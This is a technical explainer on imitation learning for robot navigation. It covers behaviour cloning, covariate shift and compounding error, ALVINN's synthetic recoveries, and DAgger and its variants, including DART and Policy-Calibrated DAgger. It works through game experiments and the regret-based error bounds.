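# Imitation learning with expert correction (DAgger) for robot navigation, and what happens when the expert is wrong

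## Robot navigation, imitation and the problem of drift

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a method of training a robot in rounds. In each round, the robot acts, an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and engineers retrain it on all the data collected so far. It is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from the recorded actions of a person or another program. Researchers have used DAgger on robots that drive, fly and walk. It addresses a weakness of the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which a robot trained only on good driving has no examples of how to recover from mistakes.

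### What a navigation policy does

Navigation means reaching a goal without hitting anything. A robot's *policy* is the function that maps its observations to its actions. For example, a small wheeled robot might travel along a straight corridor two metres wide and twenty metres long. The robot is half a metre across and moves at half a metre per second. It carries a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by sweeping a laser beam around. Ten times a second, its policy receives the latest image and lidar scan, along with the position of the goal, and returns a speed and a rate of turn.

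The robot is imaginary, but similar ones exist. In *Are Learning-Based Approaches Ready for Real-World Indoor Navigation?*, Selvaraj, Mitrevski and Houben (2025) trained a wheeled robot to drive along a university hallway using similar inputs, with the goal given as a distance and direction from the robot. Other policies take the goal as a photograph of the destination, as *X-Nav* (2025) describes, or as a written instruction.

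The output format also varies. *NavVerse* (2026), a simulated test course for robots that go from indoors to outdoors, accepts velocities, waypoints, or moves from a short fixed list, such as 25 centimetres forward or 30 degrees of turn. A waypoint is a position and heading for the robot to reach, and a separate controller, running fifty times a second, converts the gap between the robot and the waypoint into velocities. The format matters for imitation because the expert has to supply actions in the same format. A person with a joystick produces velocities without thinking about them, while a route-planning program more naturally produces waypoints.

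Whatever the format, the policy works in a loop. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's actions affect what its sensors pick up next. When the corridor robot turns slightly left, its next image shows a slightly different view of the corridor. A program that labels photographs has no such loop, since a wrong label on one photograph doesn't change the next one.

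### Why engineers copy an expert

Selvaraj and colleagues compared their learned policies with a handwritten one called a potential field, in which the goal pulls the robot, every obstacle nearer than a set distance pushes it away, and the sum of these pulls and pushes gives the velocity. In a tight passage, the robot using the potential field hit an obstacle outside its field of view, while the learned policy that used both camera and lidar got through in four runs out of five. When a person walked across the robot's path, the potential field avoided them and the camera-and-lidar policy failed all five times. The researchers say it likely failed because nobody had walked in front of the robot during the demonstrations. Each learned policy had only five runs and the potential field had one, too few to show which is better.

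The usual argument for imitation learning is that it saves engineers effort. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that people can often show how to do a task that they could not program. To demonstrate navigation, a person only needs to drive the robot with a joystick.

Another option is reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error using a numerical reward. Suppose the corridor robot earns one point for reaching the far end. A policy that starts out moving at random will rarely get there, so it will have little reward signal to learn from. Engineers can add smaller rewards for progress or for keeping clear of walls, but they must design each one correctly. *NavOL* (2026) lists sparse rewards and the resulting heavy reliance on reward design among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning for navigation.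 Trial and error also leads to collisions, which are harmless in a simulator but can do serious damage in a hallway.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitation avoids most of this and generally trains faster. They also note that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, and that it can learn the expert's errors along with the skill.

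### Behaviour cloning, step by step

The *expert* is the person or program whose actions the robot learns to copy, whether or not it does the task well. The *learner* is the policy being trained. A *rollout* is one run of a policy, here one trip down the corridor, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in that run. At ten decisions a second, a 40-second trip has T = 400.

Behaviour cloning is supervised training on recorded demonstrations, without asking the expert anything further. Someone drives the robot down the corridor by joystick while a computer records the sensor readings and the driver's commands ten times a second. Selvaraj and colleagues drove 19 runs of about three metres each. They removed long stretches of standing still and created goals afterwards by picking points between 0.2 and 3 metres further along the path the robot had driven.

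The engineers then discard the order of events. As Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out, the runs become one pile of M separate pairs, each holding an observation o and the expert's action a. The policy π is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and training searches for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = (1/M) Σ ‖π_θ(o) − a‖²

which is the average squared gap between the network's command and the expert's. (Where the actions come from a fixed menu, the usual penalty is instead the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the expert's choice.) The search itself is gradient descent. A computer takes a small random batch of pairs, works out which way to nudge each weight so as to narrow the gap, makes the nudge, and repeats this over the whole pile many times. Then the engineers load the network onto the robot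 and let it drive.

The quantity L is a *surrogate loss*. It measures disagreement with the expert as a stand-in for the *task cost*, which covers what matters in the task itself, such as collisions or failure to arrive. A policy with a lower loss can have a higher task cost. A small error in the rate of turn adds the same amount to L in the middle of the corridor as it does ten centimetres from the wall, but only the error near the wall causes a collision. In the hallway experiments, the camera-and-lidar policy had the lowest loss on held-out data but hit the wall in one of five attempts at turning in a corridor. The lidar-only policy had a higher loss and never hit the wall. One collision is thin evidence, though one would expect such a result when L counts errors equally wherever they occur.

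### Drift in the corridor

A competent driver keeps the robot near the centre line. If the robot stays within ten centimetres of that line in every demonstration, the recordings will contain thousands of examples of driving straight when the walls are about equally far away, but none of turning away from a close wall.

Now the learner drives. Its heading is off by only three degrees, but after two metres it is about ten centimetres to the left, at the edge of what the recordings cover. Beyond that, the network's output is unreliable. Nearly every command it was trained on amounts to "straight ahead", so it is likely to output that here too, and at three degrees off, the robot will hit the wall after about fourteen metres. If the unfamiliar view also makes the steering worse, the robot will hit the wall sooner.

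The mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts is called *covariate shift*. It leads to *compounding error*, the growth in total error as one mistake takes the learner to places where further mistakes are more likely. Better engineering does not remove the initial mistake, for which Santana lists several sources, including limited data, noisy sensors, control delays and randomness in the world. A better driver does not help either, because the more steadily the expert drives, the narrower the strip of corridor in the recordings.

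Engineers commonly set aside part of the data to test the network, but this can miss the problem if that part comes from the same demonstrations, because it covers the same narrow strip. A large dataset may not help either. The 432,516 sensor frames that Selvaraj and colleagues report all came from 19 short drives. In their last experiment, a route planner fed waypoints to the lidar-only policy. The robot left a room and followed more than two thirds of the waypoints along a hallway, then missed one close to a wall and could not get back on track. The researchers did not test why, but a lack of recovery examples would produce this behaviour.

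### How ALVINN's maker dealt with it

Dean Pomerleau ran into the same difficulty in the late 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a version whose network took in a 30 by 32 pixel video image and a coarser laser range image, and chose how sharply to turn from 45 options. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, in which he could put the van anywhere relative to the road centre. The network then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. He hoped next to train it on a person's live driving, but he recognised that it would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

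Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, considered having the driver swerve on purpose but rejected the idea. Someone would have to switch the learning off while the van left the road and on again while it came back, or the network would also learn to leave the road. The driver would also have to swerve in many different settings, which would be slow, and dangerous in traffic.

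So he made the mistakes in software. From each camera image a program produced 14 altered copies, shifted by up to 1.25 metres to either side and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van had strayed. The steering label for each copy came from a formula. Take the point that the driver was heading for, a distance l ahead, and find the arc that reaches it from the displaced position. If driving straight on for the distance l would leave the vehicle a distance d to one side of that point, the arc has radius

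r = (l² + d²) / 2d

Pomerleau set l to the distance covered in two to three seconds, which is about 1.25 metres for the corridor robot. The joystick recordings lack examples of the corrections this requires. A displacement of ten centimetres needs a gentle curve with a radius of nearly eight metres, and one of fifty centimetres needs a sharp curve with a radius of under two metres.

Pomerleau reports in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on about five minutes of a person driving at 4 miles per hour could then drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour.

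The invented images also caused new problems. Shifting a picture leaves a blank strip at one edge, and Pomerleau first filled it in a way that smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear happened to match the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by the smear and drove badly on real images, which had none. A more realistic fill cut the average steering error on 100 test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2. Training on shifted images also did not prepare the network for changes other than displacement. One network learned to drive on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, and the van swerved from side to side when it drove back with the ditch on the left.

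The formula gives a correct label only where geometry alone determines how to recover. If the corridor robot has strayed to the far side of a parked trolley, the arc back to the driver's path may run through the trolley.

Researchers are still looking for ways to teach recovery without new corrections. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) alter the robot's record of its own position and train the policy to plan a movement that later rejoins the original demonstration. This made policies more robust on 51 simulated manipulation tasks without any new demonstrations. When a robot strays in a corridor, its camera image and lidar scan also change, and ALVINN had to simulate that kind of change by shifting images.

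### Asking the expert instead

DAgger instead lets the learner drift and has an expert specify what to do from there. The expert may be a person, who steers the robot or labels the situations it got into, or a planning program that computes a route. In *NavOL*, for example, a planner supplies waypoints while the policy explores in simulation.

Either kind of expert gives the robot the examples it was missing. The robot's behaviour ten centimetres from a wall now depends on the corrections it was given there, and behaviour cloning alone cannot distinguish good corrections from bad ones. An expert may respond half a second late, turn the wrong way, or steer using a map that the robot will never have, and training will treat each of these actions as correct. Correction teaches the robot to recover, but it also makes the robot depend on the expert. The remaining questions are how much safer the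 robot becomes in return for this dependence, and what happens when the expert is wrong.

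## The DAgger training loop, step by step

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) presents DAgger as a loop of a few lines. Here, π* is the expert, π̂ᵢ is the learner's policy in round i, and D is the training data collected so far.

1. Begin with an empty D and any starting policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, let the robot act under the mixture πᵢ = βᵢ π* + (1 − βᵢ) π̂ᵢ, where βᵢ is a number between 0 and 1.
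3. For every situation s that the robot reaches, record the pair (s, π*(s)), which is the situation and the action the expert would take there.
4. Add these pairs to D, keeping everything already in it.
5. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N rounds, then return whichever policy does best on validation.

The plus sign in step 2 stands for a random choice at each decision. With probability βᵢ, the expert's command drives the robot for that tenth of a second; otherwise, the learner's command does. Averaging the two commands could be worse than following either. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, give the example of a robot facing an obstacle that the policy would pass on the left and the expert on the right. The average of those commands would send the robot straight ahead, toward the obstacle.

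DAgger departs from behaviour cloning at step 3, where the expert's action goes into the dataset whether the expert or the learner is driving. While the learner drives, the dataset records the expert's preferred steering angle but the robot does not carry it out, as Bagnell (2015) explains in *An Invitation to Imitation*. Recording the expert's action for situations that the learner reached is called *relabelling*. Santana words the question to the expert roughly as "do you agree with this action, and if not, what should the robot have done?" The question needs a single answer, so DAgger usually assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

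Step 5 is the same supervised learning as in behaviour cloning, and engineers can keep whatever network and training code they already have.

Step 6 is needed because the last policy is not always the best. Ross and colleagues use no-regret online learning theory to prove that at least one policy in the sequence does well in the situations it reaches by itself. Validation should therefore run each policy on the robot, because a held-out slice of D would include situations that other policies reached. Bagnell writes that in practice, taking the final policy is often simplest and good enough.

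### Three rounds in the corridor

In this example, the corridor robot makes five trips in each round. It is centred when it is within 10 centimetres of the centre line, off-centre when it is 10 to 50 centimetres away, and near the wall when it is more than 50 centimetres away, which leaves less than 25 centimetres between robot and wall. The expert drives in round one and the learner drives after that. The counts below are invented, though those for round two follow from the three-degree drift in the earlier example.

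| Round | Driver | Centred | Off-centre | Near the wall | Near-wall pairs in D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Learner | 190 | 765 | 475 | 475 |
| 3 | Learner | 1,500 | 460 | 40 | 515 |

Round one is plain behaviour cloning and leaves D with no near-wall pairs. In round two, the learner drifts left on every trip and hits the wall after 286 decisions. Throughout the drift, the expert labels the correct action as a right turn, gentle at first and then sharp, but these labels do not steer the robot. The policy learns the turn when the engineers retrain it at the end of round two. In round three, the robot makes the turn for the first time, reaches the far end on all five trips and spends only 40 decisions near a wall.

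One round of correction is rarely enough, because each new policy makes somewhat different mistakes, and these appear only when that policy drives. In round two the robot drifted only to the left, so D contains nothing about the right-hand wall. In round three the robot sometimes turns back too hard and crosses the centre line, and the expert labels states on that side for the first time.

The table also shows why DAgger keeps old data. If the engineers trained on round two alone, 87 per cent of the labels would be right turns, and the new policy might well veer right from the start. The 2,000 straight-ahead pairs from round one prevent that. Bagnell gives the same reason, that pooling the data stops the policy from forgetting situations it has already learned. Old labels also stay valid, since the correct command 60 centimetres left of the line does not depend on which policy took the robot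 there. But keeping old data increases computing time. Retraining on everything after each of 20 equal rounds means processing 210 rounds' worth of data, compared with 20 if each batch were used only once.

### How often the expert drives

Ross and colleagues typically set β₁ = 1, so the expert drives all of round one and no starting policy is needed. For later rounds, they consider either setting β to zero, which is the simplest option, or setting βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1, which shrinks the expert's share by the same factor each round. With p = 0.5, the expert makes half the decisions in round two, a quarter in round three and under 1 per cent by round eight. With p = 0.9, the expert still makes 39 per cent in round ten and 14 per cent in round twenty. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero.

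The argument for sharing control is that bad early policies take the robot to places a better policy would never visit, and labelling those places largely wastes the expert's effort.

The case against the expert's help is that a robot with help does not get into the situations it will face alone. Even if β is only 0.01, the chance that the learner makes all 400 decisions in the corridor is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. With a larger β, the expert's commands would keep correcting the drift, and the near-wall column of the table might stay almost empty. Ross and colleagues prove that the gap between the situations the mixture visits and those the learner visits alone is at most 2Tβᵢ. The gap cannot exceed 2 on their scale, so the bound is informative only once βᵢ falls below 1/T. For the corridor robot, βᵢ falls below 1/400 in round 10 with p = 0.5, but not until round 58 with p = 0.9. The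 bound is a worst case, so the real gap may close much sooner.

The simplest schedule has no such gap after round one, because every later label describes a place that the learner reached unaided. It also has no p to tune. Ross and colleagues write that it often performs best in practice, and the pseudocode in both Bagnell's introduction and Attia and Dayan's *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) omits β. Wang and Kantor note that random switching can also make the machine oscillate, which makes it hard for a human expert to steer.

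### Forward Training and SMILe

A year before DAgger, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proposed two other ways to train a robot on the situations its own actions lead to.

Forward Training learns a separate policy for every time step. In Attia and Dayan's pseudocode, the expert initially acts at all T time steps, and each round replaces it at one step with a trained policy. In round 200, the corridor robot makes its first 199 decisions with 199 different learned policies, and the expert then shows what to do at decision 200. Bagnell points out that each policy is used on the same distribution of situations it trained on, so later policies can learn to undo the errors of earlier ones.

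The drawback is that each decision needs its own policy. The corridor takes 400 rounds of training, and stopping after 100 would leave the robot with no learned policy for the last 30 seconds. If a trip runs longer than 40 seconds, there is no policy for decision 401. Each policy also trains only on data from its own time step, so a turn the robot learned at decision 200 doesn't help it at decision 201.

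SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) avoids this by building up a mixture of policies. At first, the expert makes every decision. In each round, the engineers train a new policy on the situations that the current mixture reaches, then give it part of the expert's share of the decisions. The policy from round n gets a share of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, where α is a small number that the engineers choose, and the expert keeps (1 − α)ⁿ. When training ends, the engineers remove the expert and scale up the other shares so that they add up to 1.

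SMILe never drops early policies from its mixture. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the policy from round one, which is a plain behaviour clone, still makes 11 per cent of the decisions, while the newest makes 1.5 per cent. DAgger instead pools the data and ends with a single policy that always gives the same command in the same situation.

### Super Tux Kart

Ross and colleagues compared these methods in two video games. One was Super Tux Kart, a racing game. They chose a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off and the game puts it back in the centre of the track. The kart moved at a fixed speed and the policy only steered. Five times a second, the policy computed a joystick value as a weighted sum of the pixel colours on the screen, which was shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. A person supplied the steering labels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels, and DAgger and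 SMILe each ran for 20 rounds. DAgger used the simplest schedule, with the expert driving only in round one.

Behaviour cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were all similar. Bagnell puts its rate at three to four falls per lap. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, which Ross and colleagues attribute partly to its random choice among policies, some of them bad. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and did not fall at all after 15.

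Neither of the two other explanations Bagnell considers, a model too crude to steer with and overfitting to the training laps, accounts for the clone's failure. The model, a weighted sum of pixels, was adequate for the task, and DAgger used the same one. The clone's error on held-out data was also close to its training error. The clone and DAgger differed in where their labels came from.

The result comes from a single track used for both training and testing. Falling off the track does no damage in the game, but a real vehicle that learned this way would need someone to stop it before it went over the edge.

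### Super Mario Bros.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact result of each move. The learner's only input was 27,152 yes-or-no features describing a 22 by 22 grid of cells around Mario, with some recent history. Five times a second, four linear classifiers predicted whether to press left, right, jump and speed. Each round added 5,000 labels, again for 20 rounds. The simulator randomly generated fairly easy stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units in length and had a 60-second limit. The score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished.

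The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from well before one, so even further demonstrations did not show what to do right up against it. DAgger-trained players also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner labelled those moments and later policies learned to jump free.

With the simplest schedule, in which the expert controls Mario only in round one, DAgger reached 2,980 units, about 70 per cent of a stage. With p = 0.5 it reached 3,030, less than 2 per cent farther. With p = 0.9 it learned more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended. Ross and colleagues suggest that under the simplest schedule Mario got stuck in one spot and filled D with near-identical pairs, while with p = 0.5 occasional expert moves freed him, which made the data more varied. That is plausible, but p = 0.5 was the best of nine values they tried, so chance may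 explain such a small difference. The simplest schedule also required no tuning.

The experiment also offers some support for keeping old data. Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with SEARN, an older method that, like SMILe, mixes policies and trains each new one only on the latest round. SEARN's performance was unstable at its most extreme setting, where the new policy completely replaces the old one, and DAgger did better at every setting they tried.

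DAgger helps less when actions hardly affect what comes next. In a third experiment, programs read handwritten words one letter at a time, with each guess forming part of the input for the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6 per cent with supervised training on the correct previous letter and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, unlike a wrong turn, which changes the whole view.

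### What the labels cost

Ross and colleagues compared the methods at equal amounts of data, so DAgger's advantage in these games did not come from using more labels. Over 20 rounds, the data came to about 20,000 labels in Super Tux Kart and 100,000 in Super Mario Bros.

DAgger needs the expert again after each retraining, whereas behaviour cloning needs the expert only once. A planning program can supply labels at any time, but a person labelling the corridor robot as it drives has to give ten commands a second that have no effect on its motion, for instance by moving a disconnected joystick while watching the robot head for the wall. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) found that people's labels can be highly inconsistent under these conditions. It also found that with flexible learners such as deep networks, ordinary demonstrations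 may work about as well as DAgger if there are enough of them.

Many of the labels are also redundant. The three rounds in the corridor took 5,430 labels, or nine minutes of joystick use. Of these, 68 per cent came from the centre of the corridor, where the first policy already steered nearly correctly. DAgger has the expert label every situation because it has no way to identify the ones that matter.

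### DART: shaking the expert's controls

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) objected to DAgger because labelling is tedious for people, a half-trained robot may wander into danger, and repeated retraining takes a lot of computing. Their alternative, DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), leaves the expert in control throughout and adds random noise to the expert's commands.

In the corridor, the driver would hold the joystick straight, but the noise would make the robot swerve slightly. The driver would steer back, and the computer would record only the driver's command. The swerve never enters the data as a label, so DART avoids one of Pomerleau's objections to swerving on purpose.

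The size of the noise matters, since the aim is to imitate the learner's own mistakes. Laskey and colleagues first collect some demonstrations and train a policy on them. They then measure how far its commands differ from the expert's. For a single control such as the rate of turn, the variance of the noise is

σ² = (1/T) Σ (π̂(sₜ) − π*(sₜ))²

which is the average squared gap over the T decisions of a run. If the policy's rate of turn is typically off by five degrees per second, the noise has about that size too. With several controls, the same calculation makes the noise largest in the directions where the policy errs most. The gap along the expert's path probably understates the errors of a robot driving alone, so the engineers can scale the noise up by a guessed factor. The expert then gives more demonstrations under the new noise, and the policy trains on all of them.

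Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated walking and running bodies, with a trained program as the expert. DART matched DAgger on all four, while behaviour cloning did worse on two. On the hardest body, a humanoid, DART took a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection on the humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent, whereas the policies that DAgger ran got over 80 per cent less reward than the expert. Noise of an arbitrary fixed size worked poorly. For DAgger, the researchers tried several values of β and got the best results with 0.5, which is some evidence against always choosing the simplest schedule.

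They then had four people teach a real robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each method. Policies trained with DART succeeded 79 per cent of the time and behaviour clones 49 per cent. Doubling the variance of the noise lowered DART's rate to 72 per cent, perhaps because the people found it harder to control the robot. The analysis behind DART assumes that noise does not affect how the expert acts, which is a safer assumption for a program than for a person. The physical test did not include DAgger, so it does not show how adding noise compares with correcting the learner.

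*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical result that noise in the expert's actions can limit compounding error in continuous control, where the error can otherwise grow exponentially. But noise only produces recoveries from places close to the expert's own path. If the noise never left Mario pressed against an obstacle, the planner would never demonstrate how to get free.

### Policy-Calibrated DAgger: adding the noise afterwards

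Wang and Kantor wanted the benefit of noise without making the expert correct for it. Their method, published in September 2026, works in rounds like DAgger, but the expert takes over when the robot is about to collide or has stalled, then hands control back, an arrangement called HG-DAgger. The expert's corrections go into the data without added noise. Software then makes altered copies of them, in which the robot starts slightly off the expert's path, and labels each copy with a smooth movement back to that path.

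Wang and Kantor use the policy itself to decide how far off the path to start. It is a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in many small steps. They partly blur an expert's action with noise and let the policy refine it again, which gives an action between the expert's and the one the policy would have produced. A simulated robot that follows these actions stays near the expert's path when the blurring is light and settles further away when it is heavier. They run 13 levels of blurring, discard the runs that diverge completely, and fit a curve to the rest to estimate how far the policy would stray with no guidance. That distance sets the overall size of the noise, and the spread of the policy's errors along the recorded path sets its shape, as in DART.

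The tests used simulated robot arms reaching through clutter, with a planning program as the expert. On a flat three-jointed arm, behaviour cloning succeeded in 68.0 per cent of attempts. HG-DAgger rose from 79.9 per cent after one round to 87.3 per cent after five, and adding calibrated noise raised those figures to 82.0 and 89.3. With the same expert corrections, the calibrated noise improved on HG-DAgger by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The best fixed noise level did just as well, but finding it required trying five levels.

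In those trials, the best amount of noise also shrank as the policy improved. It was between 8 and 16 times the arm's typical movement per step in round one, and between 2 and 4 times by round four. The two largest levels helped in round one but did worse than no added noise in rounds four and five.

In a harder task, an arm used camera images to reach for an engine lever. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 58.0 per cent of attempts. HG-DAgger did no better, because most failures were collisions within the first second, so the expert had little chance to step in. Calibrated noise reached 68.8 per cent after one round and 63.4 per cent after two. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were only three training runs and the standard errors were above four points. The altered copies changed the arm's recorded joint positions but kept the original camera image, so the two no longer matched.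 For a robot that steers mainly by its camera, such as the corridor robot, the software would have to alter the image too. Altering the image is what smeared ALVINN's lane markings.

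## Why errors can grow more slowly than under behaviour cloning

The kart and Mario experiments compared correction with cloning in two games, but they don't show how the gap between the methods changes when trips get longer or mistakes have worse consequences. Ross and colleagues address this with upper bounds on how much worse than the expert a learner can do, one for cloning and one for DAgger.

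### How one mistake can spoil the rest of a trip

Suppose every decision has a task cost between 0 and 1. For the corridor robot, the cost might be 1 for each tenth of a second spent touching a wall and 0 otherwise. J(π) is the expected total over a trip of T decisions when policy π drives, so it cannot exceed T. Let ε be the chance that the learner and the expert choose different actions, averaged over the decisions of a trip. Any difference counts in full, however small. With cloning, engineers can only measure ε on trips that the expert drove, and the bound is

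J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

To derive it, write εₜ for the chance of a disagreement at decision t of an expert's trip. These chances average ε, so they add up to Tε. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it meets the same situations that the expert would have met, so the chance that its first disagreement comes at decision t is at most εₜ. After that, the robot may be somewhere the recordings never covered. The proof assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 at each of the remaining T − t + 1 decisions on a trip where the expert would have paid nothing. The extra cost is therefore

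J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T²ε

One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the decisions that a mistake can spoil.

For a trip of 200 decisions (20 seconds) and a learner that disagrees with the expert once in a thousand decisions, the bound is 200² × 0.001 = 40, a fifth of the highest possible cost. If mistakes are equally likely throughout the trip, the middle expression gives 20.1, because fewer decisions can go wrong after a late mistake.

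Errors can actually grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output as the next input. For a sequence of T = 200 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, Kääriäinen's formula gives 17.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.2 if one mistake did not lead to others.

### Handing over one decision later

The proof for DAgger compares the learner with the expert through a series of shared trips. In trip π₁:ₜ, the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. The expert drives all of π₁:₀ and the learner drives all of π₁:ₜ when t = T, so the difference between them is the sum of the small differences along the way:

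J(π) − J(π*) = Σ [J(π₁:ₜ) − J(π₁:ₜ₋₁)], for t = 1 to T

In each pair of neighbouring trips, the learner makes the first t − 1 decisions, so the robot reaches decision t in the same situations. The learner makes decision t in one trip and the expert makes it in the other, then the expert drives both. If they agree at decision t, the two trips have the same cost. If they disagree, the difference is the extra cost of one wrong action followed by expert driving.

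*Recoverability*, written u, is the highest that this price can be. Each bracket is then at most u times the chance of a disagreement at decision t, and adding up all T brackets gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

A factor of u has replaced one factor of T. The meaning of ε has also changed: because the learner makes the first t − 1 decisions in both trips, ε is now the rate at which it disagrees with the expert in situations it reaches by itself.

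This bound holds for any policy, including a behaviour clone. But nobody has labelled the situations a clone reaches, so its engineers do not know ε there and have no data to reduce it.

### No-regret learning

DAgger collects those labels, but each retraining changes the policy, and the new policy reaches new situations. Ross and colleagues handle this by treating the rounds as a problem in online learning, the study of repeated decisions made before their consequences are known. In round i, the engineers choose a policy π̂ᵢ and let it drive. The expert's labels then define a loss ℓᵢ, which measures how badly any given policy matches the expert in the situations π̂ᵢ reached.

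After N rounds, the engineers can look back and find the single policy that would have had the lowest average loss over all of them. Call that loss ε_N. *Regret* is the amount by which the average loss of the policies they actually used exceeds ε_N. A training method is *no-regret* if this excess, γ_N, shrinks to zero as the rounds continue:

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

Each term on the left is a policy's loss in its own situations. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so at least one has a loss of ε_N + γ_N or less where it matters. Substituting this into the bound above gives an extra cost of uTε_N + uTγ_N. For suitable losses, γ_N falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so after about uT rounds the second term is no more than a constant:

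J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T. The guarantee also holds if the robot picks one of the N policies at random before each trip, so engineers do not have to test them all.

DAgger's version of no-regret learning is Follow-The-Leader, which in every round uses the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. Retraining on the whole dataset finds that policy. Follow-The-Leader is reliable when the loss is strongly convex, meaning its graph curves like a bowl. Without that curvature, it can switch back and forth between two policies, each of which looks best until it is used. The squared loss used for the kart's policy, with its penalty on large weights, is strongly convex. A deep network's loss generally is not, so for most current robots the theorem is a guide but does not strictly apply.

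The proof also requires far more rounds than were needed in practice. With u = 2, T = 200 and only a few trips per round, it requires on the order of u²T², or 160,000, rounds. The kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds, on laps of about 1,000 decisions. The theory is therefore much better at explaining why correction helps than at predicting how much correction a robot needs.

### The wide corridor and the cliff edge

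For T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the cloning bound is 40. If u = 2, the leading term of DAgger's bound is 2 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.4. If u = 200, that term is 40, so DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

A value of u near 2 is plausible in a wide corridor. One wrong command lasts a tenth of a second, in which the robot moves five centimetres, and the expert can then steer back. If the mistake adds 1 to the loss at once, and the added loss halves at each later decision, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2 however long the trip. Ross and colleagues similarly state that u stays constant as T grows if, within a few steps, the expert is back among the situations it would have been in without the mistake.

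On a narrow path beside a drop, one wrong command takes the robot over the edge. The expert can then do nothing to recover, and every remaining decision has a cost of 1, so u is 200 at the start of the trip. A learner with a one in a thousand chance of going over at each decision would have an expected cost of 18.8 per trip, whether its training data came from demonstrations or corrections. Correction could help only by reducing that chance, and collecting the corrections would mean letting a half-trained robot drive along the edge.

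Because u is the worst case over every situation the learner reaches, one open stairwell beside an otherwise safe corridor can raise it to nearly T. The bound is then too loose, because only mistakes at the stairwell do that much damage. The action format also affects u, since a wrong waypoint pursued for two seconds does more damage than a wrong velocity that lasts a tenth of a second. Finally, u depends on the expert, and is high even in a wide corridor if the expert cannot steer away from a wall.

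Setting ε to 0.001 in both bounds also slightly favours DAgger. A clone only has to match the expert near the centre line, but a DAgger policy has to match it everywhere any of the N learners went, and a small network may do that less accurately. Even so, with u = 2, DAgger's leading term would reach 40 only if its error rate were 100 times the clone's.

### Cloning whole runs

Both bounds take ε as known, but engineers start with a certain number of demonstrations, and ε depends on how well the policy learns from them. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) redid the analysis in terms of the number of demonstrations and found that much of DAgger's theoretical advantage disappeared.

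They studied cloning with logarithmic loss, the usual choice when actions come from a fixed menu. Training minimises

Σ log(1 / π(aₜ | sₜ))

over all recorded decisions, where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Multiplying these probabilities along a run gives the chance that the policy would choose every one of the expert's actions, so adding their logarithms amounts to scoring whole runs. Suppose training chooses among |Π| candidate policies and has n demonstrated runs. Foster and colleagues prove that the fraction of runs in which the learner departs from the expert at any point is then at most about log|Π|/n, with no factor of T. (A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, and a measure of its complexity takes the place of log|Π|.)

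The next step removes covariate shift from the calculation. Until the first departure, a run looks the same whichever of the two is driving, so the fraction of runs containing a departure is the same on the learner's trips as on the expert's. Each such run costs at most T extra. The total extra cost is therefore at most a constant times

T log|Π| / n

The older analysis counted errors one decision at a time, which allowed for up to T times as many runs containing a mistake and gave a bound of T² log|Π| / n. With logarithmic loss, doubling the trip length doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it.

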